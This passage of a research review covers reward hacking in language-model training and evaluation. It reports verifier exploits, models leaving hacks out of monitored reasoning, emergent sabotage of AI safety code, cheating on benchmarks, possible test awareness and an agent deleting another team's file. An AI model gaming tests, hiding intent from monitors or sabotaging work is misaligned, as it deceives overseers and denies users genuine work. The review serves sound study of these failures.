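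Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, and they state that their experiments don't model a verifier's lasting blind spots. They also replaced the tests with a judge, a language model that predicted whether each program would pass, and a judge can have such blind spots. The model being trained finished at 0.869 with a large judge, compared with 0.884 with the real tests. With a small judge, its score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the reward from the judge kept rising. Plesner and colleagues did only one run with each judge and did not establish what the model had learned to exploit.

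### One habit that works on every problem

Persistent errors can do far more harm than they did in Zhang's experiment. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built specific mistakes into the verifier. They call an error systematic if it depends on the problem or the answer, for example on whether a certain word is present. The table shows the percentage of new sums each model solved.

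| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| A random half | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Those within 10% of the correct answer | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Those containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Those containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points. Accepting wrong answers that contained "python" left it unable to do the task, even though few answers were wrongly accepted this way at first. The model had learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output. When the accepted wrong answers were those containing "Certainly", the model added the word to answers that mostly used sound arithmetic. Once nearly every answer earned reward, it had little left to learn from and stopped improving early.

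To predict which errors cause a collapse, the researchers calculated what they call the conditional advantage. They took the answers that contain a given phrase and averaged the advantages those answers would get from a perfect verifier. A positive value means that answers with the phrase tend to be better than the others. They then trained OLMo with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four of their examples show the pattern:

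| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Share correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

When the rewarded phrase tended to appear in good answers, the model improved, but only up to a point. A phrase that tended to appear in bad answers did no harm if it was rare enough for training to remove it before the model learned to rely on it. But "reason step by" appears in the prompt and was common from the start, and rewarding it taught the model to repeat the prompt endlessly instead of solving the sum.

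The model stopped exploiting "python" when the word worked only half the time. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse.

These triggers work on every sum, so a model can learn one habit and earn reward each time. Replacing the test function in the LeetCode experiments was the same sort of shortcut. But a bug that passes the three tests for one MBPP task usually earns nothing on the next. This is probably the main reason Zhang's models didn't learn to exploit the weak tests, even though the errors persisted.

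Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reach a similar conclusion from 58 studies. They find that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce its errors. Errors that a model can't exploit may still lower accuracy. In one mathematics study they review, replacing correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The wrong references also made the verifier reject correct answers, which MBPP's weak tests generally don't do.

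Egashira and colleagues also tested replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one on some training steps. Doing this on one step in ten undid most of the damage from "Certainly" and from accepting approximate answers, but preventing the collapse with "python" required it on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work, so suppression can restore genuine performance without removing the habit that the exploit created.

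### Larger models and harder problems

Zhang's result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short tasks and at most 800 steps. Three projects that generate tests for competition programming report more benefit from better tests. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B and found that the model's improvement on medium and hard problems lasted longer with the new tests than with the original ones. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports a benefit for a 32-billion-parameter model, and *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) concludes that tests that catch subtle bugs can greatly improve how well a model programs after reinforcement learning.

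These projects were evaluating their own tests, but there are good reasons to think the benefit might be real. Competition problems have more special cases, and a program can give correct answers on small inputs while being far too slow on large ones. A few simple tests would then accept the same kind of inadequate program on many problems, so a model could more easily learn to write such programs. Larger models also learned much more from training than Zhang's did. On MBPP itself, Plesner and colleagues' model improved from 0.487 to about 0.89 with error-free rewards, though part of that gain came from finishing its answers in the required format. Zhang's model learned so little that even a perfect test suite would have had little room to show an advantage.

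## Large training runs at AI companies

Most of the experiments so far used small models that researchers could train several times, with and without an exploit. AI companies train much larger models on many kinds of task at once, and they rarely publish an exploit-free baseline. A second run at full scale would be extremely expensive. Developers also fix flaws in the environment as they find them, so it can change partway through training. Companies instead mostly publish hacking rates, which measure how often they caught a model taking a shortcut but not how often it solved the task.

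### Penalizing the model's written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and often state plainly that they are about to cheat. Researchers at OpenAI used this written reasoning to catch hacks while training a reasoning model on programming tasks (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). Two exploits had become common. In one, the model's code ended the program before all the tests had run, and in the other it raised an error that made the testing software skip them. A second model, GPT-4o, caught 95% of these hacks when it could read the reasoning, but 60% when it saw only the actions.

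The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, penalizing the model for reasoning that revealed a hack. A small amount of this training made the model more capable and better behaved. With more training, it learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning and still hacked at a significant rate.

This is one of the few results from a leading company that directly concern performance. The early gain agrees with the LeetCode experiments, where suppressing hacking also led to better performance than leaving the exploit open. But the gain is relative to training without the monitor, so it doesn't show how close the model came to an exploit-free baseline, or whether any advantage in ability would have lasted once the model hid its hacking.

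The GRPO arithmetic shows why this kind of penalty can backfire. Suppose the monitor recognizes a hack only when the reasoning mentions it, and developers cancel the reward for every hack the monitor recognizes. The table gives the advantages for two groups of eight answers. Each group has one stated hack and one unstated hack.

| Group of eight answers | Reward for stated hacks | Correct | Stated hack | Unstated hack | Failed |
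|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 2 hacked, 4 failed | 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| | 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 0 correct, 2 hacked, 6 failed | 1 | none | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| | 0 | none | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

In both groups, the penalty makes training reinforce the unstated hack more strongly. On the problem that the model never solves, the unstated hack becomes the only answer that gets any reward. OpenAI may have used a different algorithm, but any method that favors answers with above-average reward would also reinforce that hack more strongly.

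Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to accept what they call a monitorability tax, giving up any immediate benefit of training against a model's reasoning so that the reasoning remains useful for detecting hacks. This would also help keep undetected hacks out of measures of genuine performance.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google reported a similar result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During a training run, it mistakenly applied a penalty meant for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

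If these percentages are shares of all shortcuts, the total number of shortcuts fell by about 46%, while the number of unmentioned ones rose by about 77%. If they are shares of all attempts, the total rose, unless the model had openly discussed shortcuts in more than 41% of its attempts before the change. In either case, a developer who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have been too optimistic.

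Even a correct count of shortcuts would not show whether the model had become better at its tasks, because failed attempts can replace hacks, as they did under Khalifa and colleagues' strict warning. A lower visible hacking rate is therefore evidence that the model solves more tasks honestly only if someone also checks the answers that passed.

### Hacking in Anthropic's programming environments

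MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied a different consequence of hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used programming environments with known exploits that Anthropic had used to train its own models. They taught a model about these exploits, through either additional training documents or the prompt, and then trained it in the environments with reinforcement learning. One exploit was an object that compares as equal to anything, the same trick Beigi and colleagues' model discovered on the sorting problem.

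The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in settings unrelated to programming tests. For example, when the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Preventing the hacking also prevented this wider misbehavior. Inoculation prompting reduced it by 75–90%, even though the model still hacked more than 99% of the time during training.

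These measurements cover how often the model hacked and how it behaved elsewhere. They provide a strong reason to suppress hacking, but one that has little to do with programming skill. They don't show whether a model trained with the exploits closed would have solved more problems.

A developer who uses inoculation could remove most of the harmful side effects of hacking and still waste the training. As in the smaller experiments, a model that hacks almost every time gets little practice at the intended task.

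The study also started with a model that the researchers had told about the exploits. That was sensible for studying what happens after a model learns to hack, but it means the hacking rate isn't an estimate of how often the same environments would lead to hacking in an ordinary training run.

### How the scoring rule changes an ability estimate

Hacking also makes it hard to measure how capable a finished model is. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators run a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Language models, keyword searches and people flag possible hacks, and several human reviewers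 then decide how to score the flagged runs.

METR then fits a curve to the scores. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b controls how fast success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

The horizon is very sensitive to results on long tasks. If a model honestly solves 90% of one-hour tasks and 50% of ten-hour tasks, its horizon is ten hours. Suppose it also hacks 2% of the one-hour tasks and 25% of the ten-hour tasks. If the evaluators count those hacks as successes, the curve passes through 92% at one hour and 75% at ten hours, and doesn't fall to 50% until about 66 hours. If they discard the hacked runs instead, the horizon is about 25 hours.

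In June 2026, METR (2026) encountered this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The table shows METR's estimates next to the invented example.

| Treatment of hacked runs | Invented example | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval for Sol |
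|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard rule | 10 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 25 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | 66 hours | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting hacks as successes makes Sol's horizon at least 24 times as long as counting them as failures. Discarding the hacked runs left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the curve, so that estimate has a very wide interval. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust, and it regards all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

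The choice of rule can also change how models rank. The Decoder, a technology news site, compared Sol's range with METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Sol looks weaker than Mythos Preview if its hacks count as failures and far stronger if they count as successes.

Sol could probably have solved some of the tasks it hacked, so 11.3 hours may be too low. The bug-fixing agents could solve roughly 70% of such tasks without hacking, though Sol might do much worse on METR's longest ones. Running Sol again with the exploits fixed would be a better way to find out than choosing among the three rules.

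The standard rule also depends on detecting hacks. If a later model hid its hacks more successfully, more of them would count as successes, and its horizon would lengthen with no change in ability. Better concealment could therefore reduce detected cheating while raising measured ability.

### The newest models cheat less on one test

In early December 2026, several news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The reports drew on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on December 1. Its reward hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each of 20 models works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. The table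 gives results for nine of them.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

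The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be sampling error, but some of the smaller gaps may be. For example, the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Gray Swan's idea of cheating is also broader than reward hacking as this report uses the term. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. It did free up the space, so its fault was the damage it caused. A model could improve on scenarios like this by becoming more careful, without becoming less likely to rewrite a test.

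The models with low cheating rates include the most capable ones. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2, and Epoch AI later found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. But high benchmark scores don't guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee.

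The two leaders, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have similar capability scores on the index, but Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often on Gray Swan's test. The ratio is very uncertain because the test had so few scenarios, but the comparison provides no evidence that a lower cheating rate leads to a higher capability score.

### Other tests give a less tidy picture

Earlier tests in 2026 found much more cheating, and they differed on which models cheated most. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute published results for five models on cybersecurity tasks that require an agent to find a hidden string of characters. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese account of the same results, gives the cheating rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for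 GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

The three OpenAI models show no steady trend in cheating across versions. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 54 and Sol in 60, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. In other tests, Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had recorded. METR points out that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate on one set of tests is a poor guide to the rate on another.

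Claude Opus 4.6 is an extreme case. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), METR found that this model tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. The 4.1% figure for Opus 5.5 is much lower, but the tasks have little in common, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic has nearly solved the problem. It could reflect MirrorCode's early flaws more than differences between the models.

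The amount of cheating researchers find also depends on how carefully they look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes weren't genuine. Earlier audits of Cybench, a widely used set of such tasks, found far less cheating. One by NIST, the US standards agency, found it in only 0.3% of the logs examined. The audits covered different models and attempts, so better detection can't explain the whole difference, but a benchmark score published without an audit could include many hacks.

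Kouremetis also tried suppressing the cheating with instructions. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the new prompts. The cheating also shifted from searching the web toward probing the test infrastructure. Kouremetis used these prompts only on finished models, not during training.

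### Why falling hacking and rising ability don't establish cause

Companies change many things between model generations, so a newer model that cheats less and solves more tasks doesn't show that suppressing reward hacking improved performance. The new model may also be larger, with more training data, longer reinforcement learning and better tests, and any of these could raise ability whether or not the company suppressed hacking.

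A model's ability can also affect how often it hacks. Suppose a model hacks half of the problems that it can't solve. If it solves 40% of a set of problems, it hacks 30% of the set. If a later version solves 80% and still hacks half of the rest, it hacks only 10%. The hacking rate has fallen by two thirds, even though nobody has tried to suppress hacking. This could happen in practice, since models in the LeetCode experiments were less likely to turn to hacking when they could solve more of the training problems, and Thaman's agents exploited more when the honest solution became harder.

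A company might instead train the later version to avoid forbidden shortcuts without improving its ability, so that it still solves 40% of the problems but hacks only 5%. This would look just as good in a table of cheating rates. The AI Security Institute's explanation is consistent with this possibility, because the institute attributes cheating largely to training techniques, including alignment training, and not just to a model's capability.

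OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol has the same limitation. OpenAI reports in its safety overview of Astra that the model is significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls. But Astra was also a new model with new training, so any advantage it has over Sol in ability could come from almost anything that changed between them.

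A lower rate may also mean that a model is better at avoiding detection. METR raised this concern when it evaluated Sol, whose faults it found somewhat reassuring because they were obvious enough for OpenAI to catch. It warned that it could worry more if later models showed far fewer faults. METR had also seen Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, and outside evaluators can't easily rule that out.

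A company could test the effect of suppression without repeating an entire training run. It could copy a model partway through training, continue training one copy with the known exploits open and another with them closed, and test both copies and the original on new tasks where the exploits don't work. Beigi and colleagues used a similar method to study a small model. A short continuation would miss slower effects, such as the hidden hacking that Baker and colleagues saw only after more training, but it would separate the effect of closing the exploits from everything else that changes between model generations.

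## Mathematics and other reasoning tasks: checking the answer or the reasoning

Mathematics looks much harder to hack than programming. In Countdown-Code the model could edit the puzzle and its test, but in most mathematics training it only submits a final answer, which a program compares with the known answer. Blind guessing also rarely works. For example, every answer on the AIME, an American school competition that researchers often use as a benchmark, is a whole number from 0 to 999.

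A right answer can come from invalid reasoning. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Striking out both twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found a subtler case in a small Qwen model. A point goes through six rounds, each of which reflects it in the x-axis, moves it up by 2, then reflects it in the y-axis. It ends at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model worked backward but counted each step as a whole round, so it undid only six steps, or two rounds. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still right because any two rounds return the point to where it was. With five rounds, the same method would have given (−7, 1) instead of (7, 3).

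Whether flawed reasoning that happens to give the right answer counts as reward hacking depends on the intended task. It doesn't if the developer wants only the final answer. But if the developer wants a model that can solve similar problems, or whose work a reader can trust, rewarding that answer is a false positive. GRPO then reinforces the flawed method as strongly as a sound one.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which examines science benchmarks, conjectures that such habits might spread because a model that guesses an answer and checks whether it fits will earn more reward than one that gives up. The paper leaves testing this in a training experiment to others.

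### Rewarding the reasoning

Mang and colleagues sorted the flawed solutions into six types. In one type, which they call a Miracle Step, the model writes confused or invalid working and then suddenly produces the correct result. To find out where these results come from, they made the model answer without any working. The right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for the other types of flawed solution. This suggests that the model partly remembered the answers, although the researchers note that the link is only a correlation.

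They then trained two versions of Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems. One received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, while the other received a score for its whole solution. To produce these scores, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each problem, and a second small model learned to apply the schemes as Gemini would. A solution can use any valid method but loses points for unjustified steps.

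The table shows the results on AIME 2024, where each model had 1,024 attempts at every problem. Gemini judged whether the reasoning was valid.

| Share of problems with at least one | Answer-only reward | Reasoning reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | about 58% | about 84% |
| Right answer with valid reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |

Rewarding the reasoning therefore raised the share of right answers as well as the share of valid solutions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain in valid solutions is about 11 problems. With so many attempts, the measure also counts problems the model solves only occasionally, so it doesn't show how reliably the model solves them.

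Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Cases where the model ignored a condition, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero, fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions became longer and more detailed. These counts leave out flawed solutions that received full marks under the marking schemes. This could make the second model look better than it is, because it was trained to earn those marks.

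Labels from human annotators point to a smaller improvement. The annotators accepted the reasoning in 304 of 457 solutions from the model trained on reasoning (67%) and in 251 of 403 from the other model (62%). This comparison is rough because the two sets don't cover exactly the same problems. The annotators also found that Gemini rejected about 17% of valid solutions, at nearly the same rate for both models, so its errors probably don't explain the difference between them.

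It is less clear that the benefit came from checking the reasoning itself. Gemini is far stronger than the model being trained, and its marking schemes pass on some of its knowledge of what a good solution needs. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

A reasoning check can also be exploited. Of the solutions that received full marks from the small scoring model, 17.6% were flawed. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) gives an example from another kind of scoring model, which rates a solution step by step. The model gave a score of 0.973 to a step that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible.

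### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

In some tasks, a program can check the reasoning without a marking scheme. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual verifier applies the rule to the same trains and checks that it gives each one the correct label.

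A model can pass this check without finding any rule, by writing that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. GPT-5 mini did this on one puzzle. GPT-5 disguised a similar list as a rule by naming individual cars.

Helff and colleagues detect the trick by renaming all the trains and cars, leaving their colors and other features unchanged, and applying the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. A real rule still works, but a list of names fails because those names no longer exist. The check needs only the model's answer, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

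On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini never used the shortcut at low reasoning effort, but used it 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high effort. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, it found a real rule 8% of the time at low effort, 23% at medium and 44% at high. Both hacking and genuine performance rose with effort, so a rising hack count doesn't imply falling ability.

The researchers found no shortcuts in models that they believe had no RLVR training. This fits the idea that RLVR teaches the shortcut, but two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR also showed none. Helff and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, rewarding one using the ordinary check and the other using the altered-puzzle check. They scored both copies on both checks, with a maximum reward of 10.

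When the ordinary check was the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the altered-puzzle score leveled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points. So the model stopped getting better at finding rules at about the time it learned to list labels. When the altered-puzzle check was the reward, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

A small gap shows that the shortcut was gone, but it doesn't measure how much the model learned, since a model that learned nothing would also have no gap. The leveling off is more informative, but it comes from a single run, and the model might have been close to its limit anyway. The altered check might also miss a model that lists every eastbound train by its full set of features instead of its name, because renaming the trains wouldn't affect that list. Testing the rule on new trains would catch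 most such answers.

### An exact check on each reason

Mathematical solutions are hard to grade exactly, which makes it hard to measure how much harm a flawed reasoning check does. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can grade every stated reason. A security policy allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role. The model has to explain a decision by citing the features that led to it.

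There are 124,416 possible combinations of features, few enough for a program to work through them all. It can therefore list every smallest set of features that guarantees the decision. The exact reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a sufficient set that the model cited:

reward = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It also includes small penalties for long explanations and wrong decisions. In one late training example, the model cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so the formula gives about 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are enough to guarantee the decision would give this explanation full marks.

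The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps under the exact reward and under seven kinds of degraded verifier. The true reward was 0.731 before this training. The table gives the true reward afterward on policies the model hadn't seen, averaged where there were two runs.

| Verifier used for training | True reward | Cost compared with exact reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.87 | none |
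| Checks only the decision | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Uses an outdated policy | 0.86 | 0.01 |
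| Language model judge | 0.87 | 0.01 |

The verifier that checks only the decision is equivalent to answer-only reward in mathematics. The model already made the right decision almost every time, so nearly every answer earned full reward and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Its explanations ended up no better than before, because an answer-only reward can't improve the reasoning behind answers that are already right.

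With the two verifiers that ignored precision, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features, and the true reward fell below its starting point while the training reward approached 1. Random misreadings at a 15% rate also did a lot of damage, more than random verifier errors did in the programming experiments. One reason is that a 15% error rate on each of ten features corrupts about 80% of explanations.

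The outdated policy and the language model judge did almost no harm because they usually ranked explanations in the right order. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. This selection error, multiplied by the share of training steps that carried any signal, predicted the damage fairly well. Verifiers that scored explanations too generously also did more damage than those that scored them too harshly.

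The size of the damage is less certain than its direction. The verifier that checked only for sufficiency did worse than the exact one in all ten replication runs, which used other software and settings, but the gap was between 0.02 and 0.10 instead of 0.22. None of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the smaller gap.

They also tested the trained models on real security policies with unfamiliar features. The exact reward brought no significant gain on these. The two models trained with it scored 0.740 and 0.745, compared with 0.728 for the model before reinforcement learning. The skill had carried over to new artificial policies of the same kind, where the gain was 0.14, but not clearly to real ones. A developer who compared only the scores on real policies would have picked the model that had learned to hack its reward by padding. It scored highest, at 0.779, because citing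 nearly every feature happened to raise the score on this test.

### Which wrong answers to stop accepting

Selection error concerns explanations, but a similar point holds when the verifier sees only final answers. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on single-digit multiplication with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each problem. The model reached 97.4% accuracy when the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem. When it was the same for all 64, accuracy averaged 84.0% and varied widely between runs.

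The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so what it learns on one affects the others. If only one problem accepts a particular wrong answer, the other 63 train the model to avoid it, but if all 64 accept it, none of them do. Two repairs that removed the same number of wrong acceptances could therefore produce accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. Li and colleagues recommend first fixing the mistakes a model makes on many problems. Their model was far smaller than any practical language model, but the advice is consistent with the damage Egashira and colleagues saw when one word earned reward on every sum.

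### Rubrics in medicine and science

Many questions have no single right answer, so developers can instead give a language model judge a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models graded the results independently.

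At regular intervals, the researchers took the rubric items that the training judge had begun to credit and counted how many the whole panel rejected. They also had judges rate the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Measure | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New credits that the panel rejected | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |
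| Change in overall quality, rated without the rubric | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The weak judge often gave credit when an answer met only part of an item or only touched on the right topic. Training with this judge still improved the answers somewhat by the panel's standards. In medicine, the panel's average reward rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38, then fell to 0.36 while the weak judge's reward kept rising.

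HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, shows the same pattern. The untrained model scored 0.214. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 and fell back to 0.277. With the strong judge, it finished at 0.316. Training with the weak judge produced about 60% of the gain from the strong judge, and stopping that run early would have avoided some of the shortfall.

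But using a stronger judge doesn't fix a flawed rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should include and about 9% to errors or unwanted content, so the model could score higher by writing more, and its answers nearly tripled in length.

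The stronger judge raised performance as the rubric defines it, but overall quality seems to have fallen. HealthBench results don't settle the question, because its rubrics also mostly reward content. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each version only once. Language models did all of the grading in these comparisons, so the judges may share a bias.

A similar gap appears when a program checks whether a response follows instructions. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied requests with added conditions, such as using exactly five numbers. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked for an explanation with this condition and returned little more than the digits 0 to 4, which met the condition but did not answer the question.

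Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations with a reward for meeting such conditions, then again with a corrected version of that reward. The corrected version adds a bonus if the answer is about as likely, given the request alone, as the untrained model's own answers. If the likelihood is suspiciously high, as it is for repeated phrases, the answer gets no reward at all.

| Average over five configurations | Untrained | Conditions only | Corrected reward |
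|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions met | 27.0% | 44.9% | 34.6% |
| Quality of the answer, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 |

The correction removed more than half of the gain in conditions met but kept the answers as good as before. On three other instruction-following benchmarks, the corrected models beat the models before training in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the models trained only on conditions beat them in 14 of 45. This is good evidence that suppressing reward hacking can produce real learning as well as prevent harm, because the comparison is with the models before training and the benchmarks use different criteria from the reward.

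### Random rewards that raise scores

These studies mostly treat a higher test score as a sign that the reward taught the model something. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues showed that this can be misleading. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy on MATH-500, a popular set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the model was trained with correct rewards.

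Random rewards shouldn't favor right answers over wrong ones on average, so Shao and colleagues suggested that the training algorithm was responsible for the gains. The algorithm limits how far each update can change the model, and they argued that this limit strengthens the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in the style of computer code, which helps it with mathematics. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse.

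Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment and proposed a different explanation. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%. The model had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 problems before.

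Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that the model couldn't have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance on these, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. The model also did worse on MATH-500 when given the questions in its official chat format, and much of the apparent gain from training only brought it back to the score it had without that format.

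Later papers disagree about how much of the gain memorization explains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorization account and reports only a marginal gain on a benchmark free of leaked problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that contamination can't fully explain the gains, because random rewards also helped some models outside the Qwen family. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the effect depends on what the starting model can already do and on what the prompt brings out. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings.

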